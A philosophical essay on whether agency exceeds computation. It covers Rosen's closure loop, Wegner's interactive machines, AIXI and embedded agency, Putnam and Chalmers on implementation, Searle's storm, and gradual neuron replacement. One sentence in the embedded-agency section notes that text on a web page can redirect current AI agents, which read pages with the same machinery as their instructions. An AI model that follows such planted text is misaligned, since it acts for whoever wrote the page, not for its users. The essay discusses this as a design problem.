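A flawed proof can have a true conclusion, so some of Rosen's critics have tried to express his closed loop as a computation. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, use lambda calculus, Church's method of computing by repeated substitution. In this system any expression can serve as a program, an input or an output, which suits Rosen's loop because f has to be both a maker and something made. If fA means "the result of running f on A", the loop is:

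fA = B

ΦB = f

Bf = Φ

Replacing Φ and B in the second equation by what the other two say about them gives

f = ((fA)f)(fA).

So f has to equal an expression that contains f. Lambda calculus has a standard operator for this, Y, which turns any rule G into an expression YG such that YG = G(YG). If G is the rule "take x and form ((xA)x)(xA)", then f = YG solves the equation, and B and Φ follow from it. Since lambda calculus can compute only what Turing machines can, Mossio and colleagues conclude that closure to efficient causation is computable. They use the same method to solve the version in which f has two functions.

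Rosen's definition of "simulable" requires a Turing machine to halt with the answer, and this program never halts. Mossio and colleagues reply that running forever is not the same as being uncomputable. They are right, and a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is a simple example. But the counting program produces output as it runs, and theirs does not. To run f, a computer must first work out ((fA)f)(fA), which requires running f, which requires working out the same expression again, so it never gets to use A. B and Φ also run forever without output, for the same reason.

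The equations have simpler solutions too. If A, f, B and Φ are all the program that returns its input unchanged, all three equations hold and every computation halts. A solution therefore doesn't have to resemble a metabolism. Mossio and colleagues recognise this limitation. They present their result as proof that computable solutions exist, and suggest looking for more lifelike ones made of three programs that each write the next. Such loops are possible, because programmers have written them as puzzles.

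Some defenders of Rosen had argued that his loop is uncomputable because it is impredicative, meaning that it defines something by reference to a whole that includes it. "The tallest person in the room" is an everyday example, and we can find that person by measuring everyone. Mossio and colleagues answer that Rosen's loop is circular but not impredicative, and that some impredicative systems of logic are computable anyway. According to them, two of these defenders, Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, later accepted that impredicativity need not make something uncomputable.

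### The form of the loop and the physical loop

A defender can still say that these programs reproduce only the form of the loop. Mossio and colleagues largely agree. They say that the only efficient cause in a Turing machine is the head that reads and writes the tape, and that no machine people have built makes its own head by running. Rosen himself distinguished a model, whose efficient causes correspond to those of the original, from a simulation, which turns the original's efficient causes into data. In a simulation of a cell, for example, the enzymes that cause reactions become data for the computer to process.

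This is a fair description of what a simulation leaves out, but it applies to everything we simulate. In a simulated pendulum, the string that holds up the weight is also just data. If that made a system uncomputable, pendulums would be uncomputable too. The missing physical loop is a reason to doubt that a simulated cell is alive, but not to doubt that a computer can work out what a cell will do.

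In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) similarly separate Rosen's two claims. They regard it as uncontroversial that an organism must generate its own catalysts, but say his further claim that organisms cannot have simulable models "has led to much argument". Four of the five authors had also worked on the 12-number example.

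Two of them then helped to simulate a system that makes all its own catalysts, described in *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* (Piedrafita, Montero and colleagues, 2010). The catalysts continually break down, and the system has to replace them. It can settle into a "dead" state where nothing happens or a stable state where the reactions keep going. Adding enough of one catalyst can move it from the dead state to the active one, and it can recover after a catalyst disappears completely. *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure*, a later paper by members of the same group, describes a simple (M,R)-system running on a computer.

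These simulations go further than the lambda calculus solution, because in them something recognisably like a metabolism keeps itself going. Someone who holds strictly to Rosen's mathematics could object that making all the catalysts isn't enough, since the small network of s, t and u did that and still had no β. But the same objection might apply to living cells, in which case Rosen's proof would not apply to them either.

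Palmer, Williams and Gatherer recast Rosen's system as an X-machine (*Rosen's (M,R) system as an X-machine*, 2016). They warn that if Rosen was right, computer models of whole biological systems will be approximate at best. An X-machine moves between a finite number of states, as a Turing machine does, but each move can apply any chosen operation to a store of data. If a Turing machine can compute every one of those operations, it can also compute whatever the X-machine does, but an X-machine with an uncomputable operation may do more than any Turing machine. Recasting the loop as an X-machine therefore counts against Rosen only if all the operations are computable and the loop stays intact.

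*Rosen's (M,R) system in Unified Modelling Language* (2016) explains why no software version has settled the dispute. Critics could always say that the programmers had changed the (M,R)-system while coding it, and so had only approximated it. This criticism may be right in a particular case, but it would be more convincing if Rosen's defenders said in advance what a faithful version had to do. For example, they could name a measurable property of a cell that every simulation must get wrong.

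Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, argues that some enactivists, who base mind on self-maintaining life, rely on Rosen's argument even though they reject two of its assumptions. It treats a living system as unchanging over time and independent of what it is made of. Adding time also makes the loop much less mysterious, because a cell's current enzymes help to make the enzymes it will have an hour later. A computer can track the amount of each enzyme and update it step by step, without first finding an enzyme that made itself.

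### Do recent theories still need uncomputability?

Some recent writers, including Azadi as well as Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, still connect agency with the limits of computation. But Azadi also requires an agent to maintain its own organisation, and that requirement would make just as much sense without undecidability.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) base their theory on self-maintenance. They start from a later model related to Rosen's, in which a cell fabricates and assembles its parts, and add the time each process takes. They distinguish four conditions that other writers often treat as one.

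| Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates the structures that keep it going, using matter from outside |
| Goal-directedness | Tends to keep itself in conditions where it can survive |
| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen |
| Open-endedness | Changes what it can sense and do, and what counts as success for it |

None of these conditions refers to computability. López-Díaz and Gershenson even describe such a system as a type of Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that depend on one another. In their version, the probabilities also change with the system's history.

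Open-endedness comes closest to supporting Rosen's conclusion that no program could model an organism, but it rules out only models whose variables we fix in advance. Such a model could not describe an organism that keeps acquiring new variables. A program can create new variables while it runs, though, and a Turing machine never runs out of tape to store them.

Without uncomputability, these theories need another way to separate organisms from other things that keep themselves going, such as a candle flame, which melts the wax that feeds it. López-Díaz and Gershenson agree that stability is not enough, since flames, hurricanes and thermostats all have it. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, offer a more exact test. A constraint channels a process without being used up while doing so, as an enzyme channels a reaction. In an organism, the constraints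 depend on one another to be produced and maintained. A candle's wick also channels wax to the flame, but the flame gradually burns the wick and never makes a new one.

*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) argues that the same idea can explain why some effects of a part count as its function. Pumping blood is a function of the heart because it helps maintain the body that maintains the heart, while the thumping noise is a side effect. This gives us a standard for judging when a heart is working badly, and we can apply it whether or not a computer could predict every beat.

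Basing agency on self-maintenance alone also means giving up a general argument against artificial agents. Louie insisted that Rosen had called life uncomputable but had not said artificial life was impossible. If a robot could continually rebuild its own worn parts, including its processor, it would meet the material condition whatever program it ran.

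## Does interacting with a world exceed what a Turing machine describes?

An organism stays alive by responding continually to its surroundings, but a Turing machine has its whole input on the tape before it starts. The computer scientist Wegner (1997) concluded from this difference that interaction is more powerful than algorithms. He argued that a machine that accepts no input while it computes cannot drive a car home or run an airline's reservation system. *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction* (Wegner, 1996), a draft of the same article, compares an algorithm to a sales contract, which exchanges one output for one input, and an interactive system to a marriage contract, which has to cover whatever happens for as long as it lasts.

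### A program whose input depends on its output

Suppose a player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 7. Each time, a program guesses the middle of the remaining range, and the player answers "higher", "lower" or "correct". If the number is 6, the program guesses 4, the player answers "higher", the program guesses 6 and the player answers "correct".

We could describe this game as a function that turns the input "higher, correct" into the output "4, 6". This function leaves out that the program guessed 4 before it had any input, and that the player answered "higher" because of that guess. It also leaves out what the player would have answered to other guesses. If we recorded the two answers and played them to a program that starts by guessing 7, it would get the answer "higher" when the right answer was "lower".

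A better description uses a function F from all the answers so far to the next guess:

guess<sub>t+1</sub> = F(answer<sub>1</sub>, …, answer<sub>t</sub>).

| Answers so far | Next guess |
|---|---|
| none | 4 |
| lower | 2 |
| higher | 6 |
| lower, lower | 1 |
| lower, higher | 3 |
| higher, lower | 5 |
| higher, higher | 7 |

This table covers every game the program can play, and a Turing machine can easily compute it without anyone knowing the player's number in advance.

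Wegner's formal argument is that no finite tape can hold the input to an interactive system, because someone outside can always add to it. That is true of the whole input stream, but the next output depends only on the finite part that has already arrived. *Modelling interactive computing systems* (Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy, 2022) reports a later argument by Wegner and Dina Goldin that no computable function could predict everything that affects a car's journey home. No human driver could either, and the same answer applies, because a driver only has to turn what has happened so far into the next movement of the wheel.

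### Memory between exchanges

The University of Edinburgh course notes *Feedback on Wegner Paper* point out that Wegner's article does not formally define an interactive system. Goldin and three colleagues gave a formal definition in *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (2004). Their persistent Turing machine reads an input, computes until it produces an output, and then reads the next input. One of its tapes keeps its contents between exchanges. *Interactive Computing*, a book chapter sympathetic to Wegner, illustrates the model with Goldin's example of a telephone answering machine.

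| Input | Output | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| record A | ok | A |
| record BC | ok | ABC |
| erase | done | empty |
| record D | ok | D |
| record E | ok | DE |
| play back | DE | DE |

If "play back" had come third, the output would have been ABC. The output is therefore a function of the current input and the memory, not of the current input alone.

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, show how to make a persistent machine out of an ordinary Turing machine with separate tapes for input, output and working. They change every rule that leads to the halting state so that it leads back to the starting state instead. The machine then reads more input, with its earlier work still on the working tape. It never halts, but its rule table is still an ordinary one.

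Letting the world write on the tape during the run does change Turing's original set-up, as a defender of Wegner could object, but Turing had already considered such changes. In 1936 he also described "choice machines", in which an outside operator makes some decisions during the run. In 1950 he proposed a test in which a computer exchanges typed messages with a person, and Cockshott and Michaelson note that he saw no need for a new kind of machine.

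Goldin also proved that persistent Turing machines form an infinite hierarchy of expressiveness, with ordinary Turing machines at the bottom. The levels correspond to how many exchanges an observer watches, not to increasing computing power. Suppose one very simple program always outputs 0, and another outputs 0 three times and then 1 forever. An observer has to watch four exchanges to tell them apart.

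A full map of a persistent machine's possible exchanges may, however, be uncomputable, as Erkens points out in *The Turing machine model extended with interaction*. Each exchange can contain a calculation that might never finish, so drawing the map could require solving the halting problem. Erkens prefers a rival model, the reactive Turing machine, which can send or receive a symbol at every small step and whose map is always computable. The uncomputability comes from treating a whole calculation as a single step, and it gives the machine no extra abilities.

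### More to describe, but nothing more to compute

Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, replied to Wegner that Turing machines can compute every function that interaction machines can, so the Church-Turing thesis survives. Martin and colleagues think such replies miss Wegner's point. They argue that "more expressive" can mean computing more functions or describing more kinds of behaviour, and that Wegner meant the second. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope* likewise argues that formalisms with the same computing power can differ in what they express.

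Martin and colleagues credit the computer scientist Robin Milner with showing that a list of possible histories is not enough to compare interactive systems. We also have to know which choices remain open at each point. For example, suppose one drinks machine lets a customer choose tea or coffee after putting in a coin. A second machine selects one drink at random when the coin goes in, and only the button for that drink works. Both machines have the same two possible histories, coin then tea and coin then coffee. But a customer who wants tea can always get it from the first machine and only sometimes from the second. A Turing machine could control either drinks machine, though it would need a source of randomness for the second.

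Wegner's words don't always fit the charitable reading. To show that his view had a distinguished history, he cited Turing's 1939 "oracle" machines, which do compute more functions than ordinary Turing machines because they can consult an outside source that answers uncomputable questions. Wegner also claimed that a program that only repeats its input has richer behaviour than any Turing machine. His example is a person who knows no chess but plays two masters at once, copying each master's moves to the other board, and so can win half the games.

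The chess in this example comes from the masters. We could replace them with two chess programs and run all three programs on one computer. Wegner accepts that a closed system like this is algorithmic, so by his account the copying program exceeds algorithms only when we leave its partners out of the description. The Edinburgh notes similarly argue that what Wegner calls interaction becomes ordinary parallel computing once we include the other party in the model.

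The environment can supply things that a closed machine could not produce. Cockshott and Michaelson imagine a computer with a start-up chip of 2<sup>19</sup> bits (64 kilobytes) and a blank disk. Without input, everything it stores or prints can be described in about that many bits, plus a few to specify how long it has run. A keyboard or a network connection removes this limit, and they accept that Wegner's distinction has some practical value here. *Paradigms for computation*, an essay on how computer scientists' picture of programs has changed, uses language models as a modern example. A fairly simple learning procedure takes in so much text that it produces a far more complicated program.

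Even a complete change of program fits Turing's description. *Interactive Computing* mentions a rover on another planet that receives new software when it meets something unexpected, and concludes that no function can describe what the rover does. But a universal Turing machine takes programs as input, so the new software is more input.

A machine could give uncomputable answers only if the world supplied something uncomputable. Martin and colleagues describe a model by Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann in which an interactive machine can consult "advice", a table that may be impossible for any program to produce. Suppose the table lists how many programs of each length halt. If there are eight programs of some length and the number listed is five, the machine can run all eight side by side until five have halted. The other three will never halt, so the machine has solved the halting problem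 for those eight programs, even though each of its own steps was computable.

Random input is easier to find than such a table, but it doesn't help in the same way. A program that prints the results of endless coin tosses will almost certainly produce a sequence that no Turing machine could, because there are far more endless sequences than programs. But Karel de Leeuw, Claude Shannon and colleagues proved in 1956 that fair coin tosses don't let a machine compute any definite function that it couldn't compute without them.

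Interaction can be useful without breaking this limit. In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, Aaronson replies to Wegner and Goldin that theoretical computer scientists have always modelled interaction when they needed to, citing interactive proofs among other examples. In a simple interactive proof, a friend wants to convince a colour-blind person that two balls have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether they changed places. If the balls looked the same to everyone, the friend would have to guess, and would have only about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. A list of answers written before the coin tosses would prove nothing, so the exchange matters, but it involves nothing uncomputable.

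### The loop between an agent and its environment

Most formal theories of agents are already interactive. In each cycle, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and often a reward, which the agent uses to choose its next action. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent by its goal, its memory, the actions and observations available to it, and a "policy generator" that works out what to do while it runs. His slogan is "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal", but he accepts that the trained model inside a current AI agent is a fixed mathematical function when in use. His proposal is about which concepts engineers need, such as budgets and authority, and requires no more computing power than a Turing machine has.

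AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of an agent in this loop. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. Each program takes the agent's actions as input, so later observations can depend on earlier actions. AIXI keeps only the programs that would have produced exactly what it has observed so far, and gives more weight to shorter ones. If one action remains, the value of action *a* is

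V(a) = Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> R<sub>q</sub>(a) / Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>,

where the sums cover the remaining programs *q*, ℓ(q) is the length of *q* in bits, and R<sub>q</sub>(a) is the reward that *q* would give for *a*.

Suppose only two programs remain, with lengths of 10 and 12 bits. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The shorter program gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button, and the longer one gives a reward of 3 for pressing the right. Neither gives any reward for the other button. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left button and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the right, so AIXI presses the left. If two presses remain, AIXI also accounts for the fact that the first will reveal which program is running. The expected total reward is then 2.2 for starting with the left and 2.0 for starting with the right.

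All the environments on AIXI's list are programs for a Turing machine, so the loop itself is computable. AIXI is uncomputable because it has to consider every program. Some programs will run forever without printing the next observation, and no general method can identify them all. We can improve our estimates of the weights by running the programs for longer, but we can't always tell how far off they still are. *Paradigms for computation* notes that Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI uses, is therefore not strictly an algorithm.

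This is a limit of computation, but it affects only an agent that considers every program. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only strategies that are at most *l* bits long and run for at most time *t*. It needs about t × 2<sup>l</sup> steps for each action. If *l* is 100, that is more than 10<sup>30</sup> times *t*, so nobody could use it in practice.

### An agent inside its world

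AIXI remains outside its world even when it is made computable. In both versions, the agent and its environment exchange only observations and actions, so the environment cannot affect the agent's computer in any other way. AIXI therefore plans as if it will always keep choosing the best action, even if its next action would damage the computer it runs on. It also considers only computable worlds, which rules out any world that contains AIXI, because AIXI is not itself computable. AIXItl has a similar problem, since it takes far longer to choose an action than any strategy it considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Hutter turned several such criticisms into exact mathematical claims, mainly about a version of AIXI that also predicts its own actions.

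Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe the general difficulty in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They contrast a video game player, who is separate from the game and can think about it as a whole, with an agent that is part of its world, smaller than that world and made of the same materials. They divide the resulting problems into four groups, concerning the agent's parts, its choices, its successors and its model of the world.

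An agent made of parts may contain parts that work against it, as a body may contain cancer cells. The world can also alter an agent's goals. Foster points out that current AI agents process web pages with the same machinery as their instructions, so text on a page can redirect them. AIXI's goal is fixed from outside, so the model omits this danger. These are design problems, and no theorem in computability theory makes them unavoidable.

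Choosing is harder to define for an agent that is part of the world. Suppose an agent can take either a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar note, and it has worked out from its own program that it will take the 5. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is true, so "if I take the 10, I will get nothing" counts as true. An agent that relied on such statements might take the 5 because of them. AIXI avoids this by treating its own action as not determined by any fact about the world. Researchers have not agreed on what "if I took the 10" should mean, and greater computing power would not resolve the question.

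The third problem arises when an agent builds a successor, or changes itself, and wants to be sure that the new version will reason correctly. If it accepts only successors whose reasoning it can prove sound, Gödel's result about consistency prevents it from approving even one that uses the same axioms. This limit applies to formal proof, so the agent could settle for high probability instead. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues published a computable but extremely slow method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about the probabilities it will assign later.

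The agent also has to fit its model of the world into a small part of that world. Its *n* bits of memory have 2<sup>n</sup> possible states. If the world contains that memory and just one more independent bit, the world has 2<sup>n+1</sup> possible states, so the agent can't have a different memory state for each world state. This limit applies to every finite agent, including a person, and would still apply if brains did something uncomputable.

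An agent that tries to predict itself faces another difficulty. Suppose it has a device that forecasts whether it will turn left or right, and it always does the opposite. No definite forecast can be correct, even if the device is more powerful than any Turing machine. But the device can give a probability, and a forecast of one half is correct if the agent responds to it by tossing a fair coin. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano used this idea to define a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that can answer questions about agents that consult it.

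Such devices let agents like AIXI consider worlds that contain agents like themselves. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Alexander Meulemans and colleagues described idealised agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. When several of these agents share a world, each can use its predictions about itself to reason about the others, which makes new forms of cooperation possible. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues also showed in 2025 how to build a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the class itself. The construction is "limit-computable", meaning that a program can keep revising each answer until it stops changing, but there may be no way to tell when it has stopped. Theorists can therefore repair AIXI's exclusion from its own list of worlds, though a real agent could only approximate the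 repaired version.

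## Is simulating an agent the same as being one?

Even if a program could reproduce everything an agent does, including its dealings with the world, someone could still deny that running the program produces an agent. Results about what Turing machines can compute will not settle whether computing agency is the same as having it. The answer depends on what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation, and on whether a computation is enough for agency.

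### A governor that does no calculations

In 1788 James Watt fitted a steam engine with a governor to keep its speed steady. The engine turns a spindle with two weights hanging from it on hinged arms. If the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. At a steady speed, each arm makes an angle θ with the spindle, where

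cos θ = g / (l Ω<sup>2</sup>).

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), l is the length of the arm and Ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms 0.25 metres long, the angle is about 37 degrees at 67 turns a minute and 52 degrees at 76.

A computer can work out these angles, but no part of the governor calculates a cosine. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared the governor with an imaginary device that repeatedly measures the engine's speed, subtracts the target speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Both would keep the engine steady, but only the imaginary device would do so by calculating. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands use the example to separate the claim that we can model a system computationally, which is about our descriptions, from the claim that the system implements a computation, which is about how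 it works. They think that only the first is true of the governor, and add that a governor run by an algorithm would do the job much less well.

The governor and van Gelder's calculating device are both agents in the cybernetic sense, because each brings the engine back towards its target speed when the load changes. This kind of agency therefore doesn't depend on whether a system computes.

### Do mechanisms leave room for an agent?

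Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands have a more demanding kind of agency in mind, and they doubt that any mechanism can provide it. Their overall argument goes roughly like this:

1. An organism can stay alive only if it responds to its surroundings in consistent ways.
2. We can describe consistent responses as a mechanism, and a Turing machine can follow the description. This applies even to theories that reject the computer as a model of the mind, such as autopoiesis.
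3. In a mechanism, the current state and the input fix the next state, so there is nothing left for an agent to decide. If we add an inner part that does the deciding, the same problem arises for that part.
4. If agency is real, organisms may therefore be exploiting something that no algorithm can describe.
5. Its influence must be very small, because too much irregularity would destroy the consistency that keeps the organism alive.

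Their own point about the governor weakens step 3. They say the operations in a computational description are "by definition devoid of mind". But if describing the governor computationally doesn't make it a computer, then describing an organism without mentioning an agent doesn't show that there is no agent. They could reply that a fixed chain of causes leaves no room for a decision, however we describe it. That is the old argument that determinism rules out free will, which isn't specific to computation.

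Their most concrete evidence comes from robotics. Garvie and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that steered a robot by sight. The search adjusted the size of individual transistors on a chip and the connections between them. The circuit relied on peculiarities of that chip, and it worked significantly worse when the researchers moved it to another chip or even to another part of the same chip. Simplified circuits and algorithms based on the researchers' analysis of the circuit failed to reproduce its behaviour.

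Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands find it hard to imagine how anyone could show that this circuit's behaviour is computable. But the failed copies show only that the simplified descriptions left out some physics that mattered. A computer might still be able to simulate the circuit from a full description of the chip. The experiment is better evidence that what a part does can depend on its material in ways a wiring diagram doesn't show.

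### When does an object carry out a computation?

Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and the computation it carries out "implementation". The simplest account is that an object implements a computation if its physical states correspond, in the right order, to the computation's states. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy, because almost any object would then implement any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table of rules for moving between them. His proof covered automata without inputs, but the example of a thermostat illustrates both his method and its weakness.

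The two-state thermostat described earlier switches on below 19 degrees (cold), switches off above 21 (warm), and otherwise (mild) stays as it was. The table shows four minutes of its operation alongside the temperature of a stone warming up in the garden at the same time.

| Minute | Room | Thermostat | Stone | Our label for the stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mild | off | 14.0° | off |
| 1 | cold | on | 14.1° | on |
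| 2 | mild | on | 14.3° | on |
| 3 | warm | off | 14.6° | off |
| 4 | mild | off | 14.8° | off |

With these labels, the stone goes through the thermostat's states in the right order. We could have matched it to any other sequence, because its temperature was different every minute and we chose the labels afterwards. If such a match were enough to implement a program, and implementing the right program were enough for agency, every stone would be an agent.

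David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that an automaton's table also specifies what would happen in circumstances that never arose. If the room had been warm in minute 2, the thermostat would have switched off. The stone would still have been at 14.3 degrees, which we labelled "on", so it doesn't implement the thermostat.

Chalmers recognised that this condition is still too weak. Suppose a device in the room records every temperature reading. We could label its record "on" whenever the last reading outside the mild range was cold, and "off" otherwise. These labels would be right for every possible series of readings, yet the recorder controls nothing. Chalmers therefore required separate parts of a computation's state to correspond to separate parts of the object. This doesn't rule out the recorder, because a thermostat's state has only one part. For agency, a simpler solution is to require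 the state to have the right effects. This excludes the recorder, because its "on" state doesn't heat the room as the thermostat's does.

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computing system must also have the function of processing its inputs according to a rule that depends on differences between the inputs, not on what they are made of. A pocket calculator has this function, so it computes even though it is not an agent. A stone lacks it, and so does Watt's governor, whose function is to control an engine. The governor therefore does not compute on this account, although it is an agent in the cybernetic sense.

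Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that even a mechanistic account leaves too much to the observer. They describe an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts only if both of its inputs are at 5 volts. If we take 5 volts to mean "true", the gate computes AND. If we take 0 volts to mean "true", it computes OR, because its output is "true" whenever at least one input is. Both readings cover every possible input, so Chalmers's condition doesn't rule out either. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that computation is a description we apply to a system, not something in the system itself.

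They are right that the choice between AND and OR is ours. But suppose we connect the gate to a safe with two keys, each of which supplies 5 volts when turned. The safe opens only if both keys are turned, whatever we call the gate. If agency depends on what a system does, being able to relabel its states doesn't make its agency a matter of interpretation.

The condition about unrealised circumstances has a strange consequence for theories of consciousness. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) describe a case in which replaying a recording leaves a brain's activity unchanged but removes the responses it would have made to other stimuli. This degrades the computation while the activity stays the same, which they take as a challenge to the idea that consciousness arises from computation. The consequence is much less strange for agency. Suppose someone disconnects a thermostat's sensor and feeds the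 thermostat a recording of the readings it would have received anyway. The room stays just as warm, but the thermostat is no longer regulating it, because opening a window would not change the heating.

### Storms and sums

The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched. Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) builds a similar distinction into a theory of computation, between simulating a process and "instantiating" it, which means making it actually occur. Bishop and Nasuto, who develop Lerchner's argument, say that a system instantiates a process only if it physically is that process.

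The usual reply is that a simulated calculation is a calculation. If a laptop simulates a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5, it displays 12, which we can use to pay a bill. The laptop, the calculator and an abacus work in physically different ways, but they all add. Addition only requires relating numbers correctly, whereas a storm has to move air and water. Whether agency is more like addition or a storm depends on which meaning of agency we use.

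In the cybernetic sense, whether simulating an agent is the same as being one depends on the agent's target. A simulated thermostat in a simulated house doesn't heat a real room, but the same program connected to a real sensor and heater will. If the target is an arrangement of data, the program doesn't need to be connected to anything. The sorting cells that Zhang and colleagues programmed put an actual list in order in the computer's memory.

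In the organisational sense of agency, simulating an agent does not create one, just as simulating a storm does not create a real storm. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that an agent's organisation must be able to produce the constraints through which it continues to act, but a simulated cell does nothing to sustain the computer that runs it. Someone might object that the cell does make its simulated enzymes. However, a simulated storm also soaks the simulated ground, and that does not make the storm wet.

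The sense of agency that involves beliefs and desires is the hardest to classify. Choosing an action looks like doing a sum, in that simulating it is the same as doing it. If a program simulates a chess player who compares three moves and picks the best, it has compared three moves and picked one, and we can play that move on a real board. But this kind of agent also needs beliefs about something. Searle argued that a program only rearranges symbols without understanding them, and that adding a camera and limbs would only give it more symbols to rearrange. Bishop and Nasuto describe a chess program whose output controls a strip of coloured lamps in an art installation. They say there is no fact about what such a program is doing apart from how people use it.

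That is a good reason to doubt that computation alone gives a program beliefs about chess. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a robot has beliefs when it uses an internal map to get around a room. If someone moves the table, the robot will bump into it until it corrects the map, so the map can be wrong no matter what people use the robot for. Searle would deny that this amounts to belief, but the comparison with a storm doesn't show that he is right.

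### Can a functionalist insist on self-production?

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, not by what it is made of. Enactivists seem to reject this, since they base mind on life. In *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, Gonçalves (2025) argues that they are functionalists of an unusual kind. The role that matters to them is that of a whole organism producing and maintaining itself. If something made of silicon did the same, it would be alive and capable of cognition by their own definitions.

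Functionalism is compatible with Searle's point about storms, because it allows a change of material without implying that a simulation of an agent is itself an agent. A cell membrane's role is to hold molecules together. Some other material might do that, but a simulated membrane doesn't hold any molecules. A functionalist can therefore deny that a simulated cell is an agent and still accept that an artificial cell could be one.

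Bishop and Nasuto also allow that a non-biological system might qualify, but they reject functionalism. They argue that "the right organisation" is an abstract category, so an observer has to decide which systems belong to it. That objection also applies to their own requirement, a metabolism that produces all its own parts, because bacteria and whales meet it in physically different ways. To set their requirement apart, they rely on Rosen's argument, completed by Louie, that no mechanism can produce all its own parts. Even if the mathematics is correct, they would have to show that real cells fit the definitions it uses.

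One of Bishop and Nasuto's examples supports the functionalist. Nasuto and others connected a culture of living rat neurons to a mobile robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and controlled its movement. Bishop and Nasuto report that the system showed no evidence of independent agency, and they conclude that living tissue is not enough without the organisation of a whole body. A functionalist would agree that organisation matters more than material, though a small culture might fail to show agency for many other reasons.

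Gonçalves's version has a drawback. Strict autopoiesis requires a self-made boundary, which is easy to identify in a cell but not in an animal. Enactivists therefore adopted a looser idea, autonomy, which requires only that a network of processes keeps regenerating itself. Gonçalves says that a person and a notebook can together form an autonomous system. But the notebook doesn't fall apart when its owner stops writing. If agency requires having something at stake, autonomy may be too loose to capture it.

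### Replacing an agent piece by piece

The roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, and Chalmers in 1995, imagined surgeons replacing the neurons in someone's brain one at a time. Each artificial neuron responds to signals exactly as the original did, so the person's behaviour never changes, and eventually the whole brain is artificial. Chalmers, who used the case to argue about consciousness, thought it would be very odd if someone's experience faded while they sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, resists this argument partly by assuming that consciousness involves vagueness.

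Whether agency survives again depends on what we mean by it. The person still reaches targets despite disturbances and still chooses between actions in the same way, so agency in the cybernetic sense survives. Agency in the sense that involves beliefs and desires also survives, if these are defined by the roles they play. Agency in the organisational sense might not, because living neurons replace their own worn parts, whereas the artificial ones might need a technician. This kind of agency could fade gradually without the person noticing, which wouldn't be odd, because we can't usually tell by introspection how our cells are maintained.

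In *The Cyborg Myth*, Jaeger criticises the thought experiment, which comes from the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced. In his interview with Brain Inspired, he said that we know what each plank does for a ship, but nobody can list everything a neuron does for a brain. A neuron's contribution depends on its context and history, and it may do things we don't expect, so we could never be sure that an artificial neuron did everything the original did. He also said that each replacement might interrupt the mind, and that the artificial parts would need maintenance from outside.

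The robot circuit that relied on the peculiarities of its chip suggests that the worry about hidden contributions is reasonable. But a replacement may not have to reproduce every contribution. Chalmers has argued that a close approximation would preserve our cognitive abilities, since neurons are noisy anyway. The interviewer said that someone with a single artificial neuron would surely be the same person. Jaeger agreed, but expected that replacing more and more neurons would eventually cause a failure. Interruptions seem less serious, because people wake from a general anaesthetic with their plans intact.

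Jaeger's conclusion is more modest than his title suggests. He told the interviewer that someone would have to show by experiment that complete replacement works, and that he was not arguing it is impossible. The artificial parts would need to maintain themselves and improvise as living cells do. He accepts that engineers might build such parts one day, but thinks this is a very long way off. If they succeeded, a person rebuilt from those parts could be an agent even in the organisational sense.

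## How can we test whether a system is an agent?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we decide whether something is an agent by asking how best to predict it. We can take the physical stance and work from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. We can take the design stance and assume it will do what its maker built it to do. Or we can take the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. In Dennett's view, we are right to call a system an agent when the intentional stance predicts it better than the other two.

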